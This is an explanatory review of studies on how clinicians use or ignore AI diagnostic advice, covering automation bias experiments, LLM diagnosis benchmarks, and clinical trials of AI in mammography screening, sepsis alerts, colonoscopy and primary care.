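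False marks had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. On 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked something, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one normal mammogram, the tool had outlined three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had flagged something there unaided, but only two did with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them. Chen and colleagues suggest that makers should work harder to avoid missed cancers than false marks, since readers may dismiss the false marks. They add that this shouldn't mean more marks overall, because cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read, against 25 for cases with none.

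The researchers chose the cases so that the tool would often be wrong, so the 14 cancers it missed out of 40 do not show how often it misses cancers in practice. Every reader also worked unaided first, so some of the change could have come from seeing the cases a second time.

Readers also behave differently in experiments than at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a set of mammograms with far more cancers than a screening clinic would see. AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut reading time from 21 seconds to 13. But even without AI, the radiologists caught many more of the cancers than the original screeners had, and raised many more false alarms. People who expect to find cancer flag more mammograms. Sánchez therefore seems right to class the evidence of harm from reader experiments as a "signal" that needs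 confirming, and the benefits of AI in breast screening as demonstrated, mainly because of MASAI, a large Swedish trial in working clinics.

### Training

After the mammography experiment, Thomas Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including displaying the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors registered in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

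Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know which advice each doctor had received scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

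Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover six cases, and both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three would have been about 28 points.

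The course didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group working without GPT-4o, so it can't show whether advice that was wrong half the time was worse than no advice.

### The same advice from a person

Clinicians may follow wrong AI advice partly for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues had more than 250 physicians read chest X-rays with written advice. Human experts had produced all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system and some as coming from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy under either label. The radiologists among them rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but wrong advice still misled them.

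So "automation bias" may often be ordinary deference to advice that looks competent. If so, a fair test of AI advice would compare it with a second opinion from a human, which doctors also sometimes follow when it is wrong. The problem is still serious, because a tool with a systematic fault gives the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask her.

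A doctor and a tool can also make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. In a randomly chosen subset, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, it also produced suggestions, but the doctor never saw them.

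When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if she could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if she could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. But if these figures are about right, more than two-thirds of the apparent cases of doctors adopting a wrong suggestion would have happened anyway. Most experiments on automation bias have no hidden suggestions for comparison, so counting how often people agree with a mistaken AI will exaggerate its influence.

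### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Supporters of explanations added after a model makes its prediction have argued that they make doctors and AI tools more accurate together. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw predictions from a standard AI model for some cases and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps, which in the biased cases highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

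The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI help. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps reduced the loss by only about two points, which could easily be due to chance. A careful reader could have noticed that the maps pointed to the wrong places, but about two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. The participants judged written cases online, and better training might have changed the result, though the doctors in Pakistan give little reason to be confident that it would have.

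A language model can state its reasons in words, whereas a heat map leaves the reader to guess why an area matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of presenting such reasons in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

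| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first choice, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% for the first choice |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

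Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the last column, where radiologists who saw a full argument for a wrong diagnosis gave that diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no argument.

Another explanation is that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning had better advice. One of the researchers' checks supports this. It included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the step-by-step argument, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the argument had no significant effect. The researchers note that this check leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. In another analysis, which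 adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two. With only 20 cases, it would be hard to separate the effect of the explanation from that of better answers.

The result for lists fits poorly with the FDA's old rule that software should offer a doctor several options instead of one. Radiologists who saw five diagnoses were much more likely to accept a wrong first choice than radiologists who saw a single diagnosis. This is weak evidence that lists cause deference, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in the two formats, and only about seven with lists and five with single diagnoses. But the result doesn't support the idea that a list makes people think harder.

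AI advice can also make people more certain without making them more accurate. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, their reasons were mixed, and sometimes the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A second reader or a worried patient might then take that confidence as independent support for the AI's answer, even though it came from the AI.

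### Good advice that doctors did not use

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Five radiology societies call this "algorithmic aversion" in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. It gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because incident reports aren't filed when doctors trust their own judgement.

The usual evidence for it is a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references, and the other half had only the references. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. Graders marked each answer on its reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

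Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 also worked through the cases alone three times, and its median score was 92%.

GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers used it alone, but the trial doesn't quite show that the physicians ignored equally good advice. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and entered each whole case with it, while the physicians had no training in prompting and could type whatever they liked. Many of them may therefore never have seen an answer as good as the one the researchers got. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might explain the gap. Some physicians probably did see the right diagnosis and reject it, but the published scores don't show how many. GPT-4's lead over the physicians without it was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

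Later systems have made the advice easier to get. The Spanish doctors in the simulated consultations didn't have to write prompts, because the assistant listened and displayed its suggestions automatically. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Their first choice was correct in 57% of consultations with it and 47.8% without it, but that improvement was inconclusive. Consultations also took about 11% longer with the assistant. The comparison was tilted in the assistant's favor because the unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. Even so, the results suggest that some of the doctors' apparent stubbornness in the 2024 trial came from how they had to get the advice.

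Language models working alone have become much better at diagnosis. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency department cases, compared with 55% for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). In October, Microsoft reported a larger gap in the same journal and announced the result under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

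Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates language models that play the parts of a panel of doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system first chooses questions about the patient's history, then examinations and tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in. This is closer to medical practice than diagnosing from a written summary in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts.

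The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and on a separate set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

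The comparison on the difficult cases is somewhat unfair to the physicians, who were generalists working alone. A hospital would normally send such patients to specialists or discuss them in a team. Access to references also made a large difference. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's earlier paper on the system, reported that it was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In 2026, it was a little over twice as accurate as physicians who could look things up. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and the system was still far ahead on those.

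Most of the system's performance comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a simple prompt scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, so Microsoft's coordination added only about four points, though it reduced the estimated cost per case. With the newer GPT-5.5, coordination raised the score on difficult cases from 72% to almost 87%, but on emergency cases the model scored about 85% with or without it. These figures come from a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026). A hospital choosing a system might therefore learn more by asking which model it runs on than by asking how the maker arranged the panel.

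The study compared the system with doctors working without it, so it can't show what a physician would do with the system's diagnosis or whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of the physicians. That should show whether the system remains accurate with real patients, but not how doctors will decide whether to believe it.

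### When always following the AI would score higher

If an AI is more accurate than the doctors using it, they might do better to follow it every time, depending on how well they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *c1* be the reader's accuracy after right advice, and *c0* her accuracy after wrong advice. Over many cases, the reader and the AI together score

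*a*·*c1* + (1 − *a*)·*c0*

A reader who always followed the AI would score *a*. That is higher when

*a* > *a*·*c1* + (1 − *a*)·*c0*

Collecting the terms in *a* gives *a*(1 − *c1* + *c0*) > *c0*, and therefore

*a* > *c0* / (1 − *c1* + *c0*)

The reader corrects the AI's mistakes in (1 − *a*)·*c0* of all cases and overrules its right answers in *a*(1 − *c1*) of them. The formula gives the AI accuracy at which these two rates are equal, so that the reader is exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

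For the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, *c1* was 0.823 and *c0* was 0.455, so the threshold is 0.455 / 0.632, or about 72%. For the inexperienced ones it is 0.198 / 0.401, or about 49%. The table also shows what each group would score with an AI that was right 70% of the time, as in the experiment, and with one that was right 90% of the time:

| Radiologists | Always following scores higher if the AI's accuracy exceeds | Score with a 70% accurate AI | Score with a 90% accurate AI |
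|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 49% | 62% | 74% |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 64% | 76% |
| Very experienced | 72% | 71% | 79% |

Following every suggestion from the AI in the experiment would have lowered the very experienced radiologists' score by about one point and raised the other groups' scores. With a 90% accurate AI, every group would score at least 11 points lower by using its own judgement than by following every suggestion.

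If the AI were 90% accurate, most of that loss would come from rejecting correct advice. The very experienced radiologists would get about 21 of every 100 mammograms wrong, and the AI's suggestion would have been right in about 16 of those. So as a tool becomes more accurate, its users can do more harm by overruling it, and making them more sceptical helps less.

The radiography study can be used to estimate when AI advice is better than none, unlike the mammography experiment, in which nobody read unaided. Participants gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, so on average the advice helped if the AI's accuracy was above 4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8), or 26%. For the students the threshold was 42%. Advice from even a mediocre tool could therefore have raised average accuracy, but only if people kept reacting to it in the same way.

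That last condition is one of several reasons not to use these thresholds as a policy. The formula holds *c1* and *c0* fixed, but readers would start to ignore a tool they found to be usually wrong, and they might stop checking the suggestions of one that was nearly always right. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may already have made readers check somewhat less.

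The formula also counts every error equally. In the eye-tracking study, the tool led readers to miss more cancers but call back fewer healthy women. These effects could cancel out in an overall accuracy figure, although a missed cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm. A screening programme would need to apply the formula separately to women with and without cancer, then decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case.

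The calculation also assumes that a tool's real mistakes are as easy to spot as the ones the researchers planted. If a real tool failed mostly on images that people also find difficult, *c0* would be lower than in the experiment, and so would the threshold for following the tool. If its mistakes were obvious to any radiologist, both would be higher. A simulated AI can't show which case is closer to the truth, so the hospital would have to collect the real tool's errors and see how its own staff respond to them.

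All these experiments used cases in which the clinician had something to go on, such as a scan or a patient's history. Suppose instead that she has no way of telling good advice from bad, and follows it in some fraction *f* of cases regardless of whether it is right. If her own accuracy is *u*, and is the same in the cases where she goes her own way, she will score

*f*·*a* + (1 − *f*)·*u*

If a clinician overrules an AI at random, the accuracy of her final decisions lies between the AI's accuracy and her own. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, following it in half the cases gives 85%. She could do better only if she had some information about when to overrule it, for example if she did so only when she was unusually sure of her own diagnosis or knew something about the patient that the AI didn't. Otherwise, giving her the final say makes the result worse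 whenever the AI is more accurate than she is.

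## Trials and comparisons in working clinics

In a working clinic, the value of advice also depends on how busy the staff are, who else sees the patient and what treatment follows. Mammography has the longest record of comparisons between care with and without software, and clinics have used two generations of that software with very different results.

### Early mammography software

In 1998, the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms through premarket approval, its most demanding route. Such programs marked suspicious areas, up to four on an average screening mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether each mark mattered. But the early evidence for the technology came largely from laboratory tests of how many cancers it could mark on selected mammograms. In 2001, US radiologists used computer-aided detection on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare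 raised its payments for the technology the next year, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted the software during that time, so the researchers could compare their results before and after. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009, including 495,818 that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it.

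| | Fenton: before adoption | Fenton: after adoption | Lehman: without software | Lehman: with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities, biopsies rose by about a fifth after they adopted the software, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. Fenton and colleagues estimated that for each additional cancer the software helped to find, clinics would recall 157 women for more tests and take biopsies from 15. The rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found no change in sensitivity and a fall in specificity from 91.9% to 91.4%.

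The earlier studies often used film, and their radiologists may still have been learning to use the software. Lehman and colleagues addressed both limitations by using only digital mammograms and by repeating the analysis without each radiologist's first year of use, which made no difference. Among 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but it fits the laboratory finding that readers can dismiss a cancer when the software leaves it unmarked. By then, Americans were paying more than $400 million a year for the technology.

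Neither comparison was randomised, and radiologists may have used the software more on difficult mammograms. A randomised trial in England, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), gave a more favourable result. Most of the 31,057 women, at three centres, had their mammograms read both by two people and by one person with the software. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers. One reader with the software found 198 and recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

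The English trial tested whether software could replace a second reader, whereas American clinics usually had only one reader and added the software. The results are still hard to reconcile, because if the software adds nothing to one reader's work, that reader should find fewer cancers than two readers do. Perhaps the English readers used the software's marks more carefully, or perhaps the second reader was adding little. Either way, the trial was a poor guide to what American clinics gained by paying for the software.

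### How MASAI used an AI score

Newer mammography programs use deep learning, and the evidence for them is much better. The main trial is MASAI, in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Researchers tested whether a program called Transpara could identify the mammograms that needed only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading.

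Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain what happened to each mammogram in the AI group:

- The software gave it a risk score from 1 to 10.
- One radiologist read it if the score was 1 to 9, and two read it if the score was 10.
- The radiologists could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or more, they first read the image without the software's marks and then turned the marks on.
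- If the score was in the top 1%, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
- If the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram went through ordinary double reading.

The developers had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of mammograms would fall at each level. In the first 39,996 women, only 7% scored 10, and most of the cancers that screening found were among them:

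| Score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 92% of mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two, but these contained only 15% of the cancers found. In the lowest group, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms for each cancer they found.

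Lång and colleagues wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", whereas most discussions treat automation bias as something to prevent. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram had a low score, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it had a high one. This is reasonable if the scores are good, because a radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare among mammograms like the one in front of her should need stronger evidence before she recalls the patient. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, the researchers made sure that the advice was often wrong.

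### What MASAI found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported how many cancers screening found in the whole trial. The main outcome, which took longer, was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported that outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

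| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Reading workload fell by 44%, and detection rose by 29%. The number of women recalled rose slightly, from 1,027 to 1,110, and the false-positive rate was about the same in both groups.

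The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly met that standard. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which overstates the result because the difference could easily be due to chance.

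The interval cancers are a better test of harmful automation bias than false positives. If radiologists had often overlooked visible cancers on low-scoring mammograms, more of those cancers should have been diagnosed over the next two years. Lång and colleagues had earlier concluded that the scores did not seem to cause such bias, because false positives had not increased. That was weak evidence, since a radiologist who trusted low scores too much would miss cancers without raising more false alarms.

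### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Sensitivity in MASAI is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group this is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Every cancer found at screening counts as a success, including any that would never have harmed the woman. Finding such a cancer is overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and other treatment she did not need.

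Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although the groups were almost the same size. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening anyway, and others may have been overdiagnosed. The trial did not measure how many there were of each.

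The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these extra in situ cancers were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel took the small invasive cancers as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". The panel may be right, but a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to matter, especially in an older woman. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because if AI mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group next time.

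MASAI also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out. Interval cancers are a sensible substitute because they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, but a difference of 11 cases is far too small to show that anyone lived longer.

### The reliance that MASAI supports

The MASAI trial supports relying on an AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. This is real deference, because nobody checks whether a mammogram with a score of 4 deserved a second reader. But a radiologist still looked at every image and made every recall decision, so the trial does not directly support leaving low-scoring mammograms unread or recalling women without a radiologist's agreement.

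The trial also tested the whole arrangement at once, so detection might have risen because of the marks, because the radiologists knew the scores, or because of the instruction about the top 1%. A clinic that bought the same software but hid the scores, or showed the marks first, would be using an arrangement that MASAI did not test.

The arrangement may explain part of the difference from the older software. Transpara put marks on only about 30% of mammograms, because its developers did not want to distract radiologists or cause false alarms. With the older programs, radiologists had to dismiss marks on a large share of normal mammograms. Better algorithms surely matter too, but neither MASAI nor the American comparisons can separate the two causes.

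### Mammography in other screening programmes

A much larger German study, PRAIM, put AI into routine use without randomisation. The main report, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covers 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. The radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software.

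The software labelled many mammograms as normal before the radiologist read them. It also had a "safety net" for mammograms it classified as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, the software showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. This happened in 3,959 cases. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The safety net showed its advice only after the radiologist had given her own answer, which is the safeguard suggested by the radiography experiment.

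*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that clinics found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. Because radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. The report also had no data on interval cancers. It is useful mainly because the gain in detection resembles the one in MASAI, even though the software, the country and the way of working were different.

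The same review describes a before-and-after comparison in Denmark. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. This is weaker evidence than a trial because other things can change between two periods. But the fall in false positives is hard to explain by radiologists becoming more cautious.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a prospective study in Korea's national programme, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. This result is more relevant to the United States than MASAI's, because there is usually no second reading there for AI to replace. The older software had failed to help in this kind of setting.

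ScreenTrustCAD, in Stockholm, comes closer to testing AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and an AI system all read the same mammograms, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, which also met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. But radiologists discussed the suspicious cases before recalling any women, so even "AI alone" included human judgement.

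*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two studies with MASAI and gets a detection ratio of 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but advises readers not to use the figure. That advice is right, because replacing a radiologist and helping one are different uses of AI, and averaging them doesn't give the result a clinic could expect from either.

### A sepsis alert that sped up treatment

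Epic's first sepsis model did badly in validations on new patients, but it did better in the one randomised trial of its alerts. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran the trial in MetroHealth's main emergency department in Cleveland over five months in 2019. They randomly assigned 598 patients to standard care with or without the alert. The alert put a flag in the patient's record and notified the department's pharmacist.

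Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. About the same share of patients received antibiotics in both groups, so the alert did not seem to make doctors prescribe them more often.

A poor predictor of sepsis can still speed up treatment. Antibiotics may be late because nobody suspects sepsis or because the order is waiting behind other work. Version 1's alerts often came only after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, but a message to the pharmacist could still get the drugs to the patient sooner.

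False alarms also take up little time if staff check each one quickly. Suppose that 12 of every 100 flagged patients have sepsis, as at Michigan, and that checking a flag takes two minutes. Staff would spend 200 minutes to reach 12 patients with sepsis, or about 17 minutes per patient with sepsis. That could well be worthwhile if the flags bring treatment forward by 40 minutes.

The trial supports using the score to decide whom to look at next in a department that has a pharmacist ready to act. It does not show that the score was accurate, or that the flag would have worked without the pharmacist. Perhaps a reminder with no algorithm would have done almost as well. The gain in days out of hospital also needs to be replicated, because more than a day and a half seems a lot for antibiotics given 40 minutes earlier, and this was a small trial at one hospital.

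### Colonoscopy and the value of small polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp. The doctor can then look at the spot, so this advice is among the easiest in medicine to check.

In trials, the boxes have consistently helped doctors find more adenomas. Sánchez describes a 685-patient trial by Alessandro Repici and colleagues in which the share of patients with at least one adenoma found rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a 1,058-patient trial by Pu Wang and colleagues, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

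The dispute is about how much patients benefit from finding these extra adenomas. In Repici's trial, the gain was mostly in small ones. Doctors found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients when they used the software and 26.5% when they didn't. For adenomas of 6 to 9 mm, the figures were 10.6% and 5.8%. Most polyps this small never become cancer. Removing them takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding, and a patient who has had several may have to return for another colonoscopy sooner.

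Supporters point to a study of more than 300,000 colonoscopies by Douglas Corley and colleagues (2014), in which patients were less likely to develop cancer afterwards if their doctor had a high adenoma detection rate. Each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk. Supporters infer that software that raises the rate should prevent cancers, but this assumes that raising the rate with software has the same effect as having a more careful doctor. A careful doctor probably finds more growths of every kind, including large and flat ones that are dangerous and hard to see, while software could raise the rate just by finding more tiny polyps.

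A Spanish trial by Carolina Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in 3,213 people with a positive stool test. Its main outcome was advanced growths, which matter more because they are the most likely to become cancer. The software made no difference to how often doctors found them, with 34.8% of patients having one detected with the software and 34.6% without it. The software may have had little to add because the doctors were experienced and the patients were high-risk.

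Guideline panels have reached different conclusions from the same evidence. In 2025, a BMJ panel made a weak recommendation against routine use, after modelling suggested that the software would prevent about 11 cancers and 2 deaths per 10,000 people over ten years but lead to several hundred more follow-up colonoscopies. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. No trial has settled the question by counting cancers, which would take many thousands of patients and perhaps a decade. A doctor can therefore be confident that the box usually contains a polyp without knowing whether finding it helped the patient.

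### A chatbot before the consultation

Language models have a much shorter record in live care. One of the larger randomised trials, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where patients often see a specialist without a referral. Before the patient sees the specialist, PreA takes a history, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes a report for the doctor.

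The analysis covered 2,069 patients of 111 specialists. One group used the PreA chatbot alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds for the control report, so they saved a little over a minute per patient overall. Patients spent more time in total, because they talked to the chatbot for about three and a half minutes.

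Patients who used the PreA chatbot rated communication with their doctor at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 for the others, perhaps because they had already worked out what they wanted to say. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. Doctors rated PreA's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, against 1.73 for the control reports, but this comparison means very little because the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex.

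The important question about deference is whether doctors simply adopted the chatbot's suggestions. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had seen a PreA report from notes by doctors who had not. It did little better than chance, which the researchers call compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text directly.

This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence that the doctors were thinking independently, because a doctor can accept a suggested diagnosis and write it down in her usual style. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of the cases reviewed. Most of the remaining notes gave no diagnosis, and outright disagreement was rare. Nobody knows how often they would have agreed if the doctor had not seen the report, because the trial, unlike the Spanish experiment with simulated patients, had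 no hidden suggestions. Of the 72 doctors who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as a valuable feature, so those diagnoses probably influenced them at least sometimes.

The trial's main outcomes were consultation length and the ratings, so it supports letting a chatbot take a history before a doctor does, at least where consultations are very short. It does not show that the suggested diagnoses were right or that patients recovered better.

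### A second opinion in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a study of medical errors at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The study looked at a tool called AI Consult, which runs OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the clinics' record system. As a clinician fills in the record, the tool checks her entries and shows a green, yellow or red light, but she still makes the decisions. Green means the tool has found no problem, yellow offers advice she can ignore, and red requires her to look at the advice before she continues.

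The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

The staff had to learn to take the tool's advice seriously before it could do much good. At first, clinicians with the tool often left red warnings unresolved. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote it, measured how clinicians used it and gave them feedback. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell from between 35% and 40% to about 20%.

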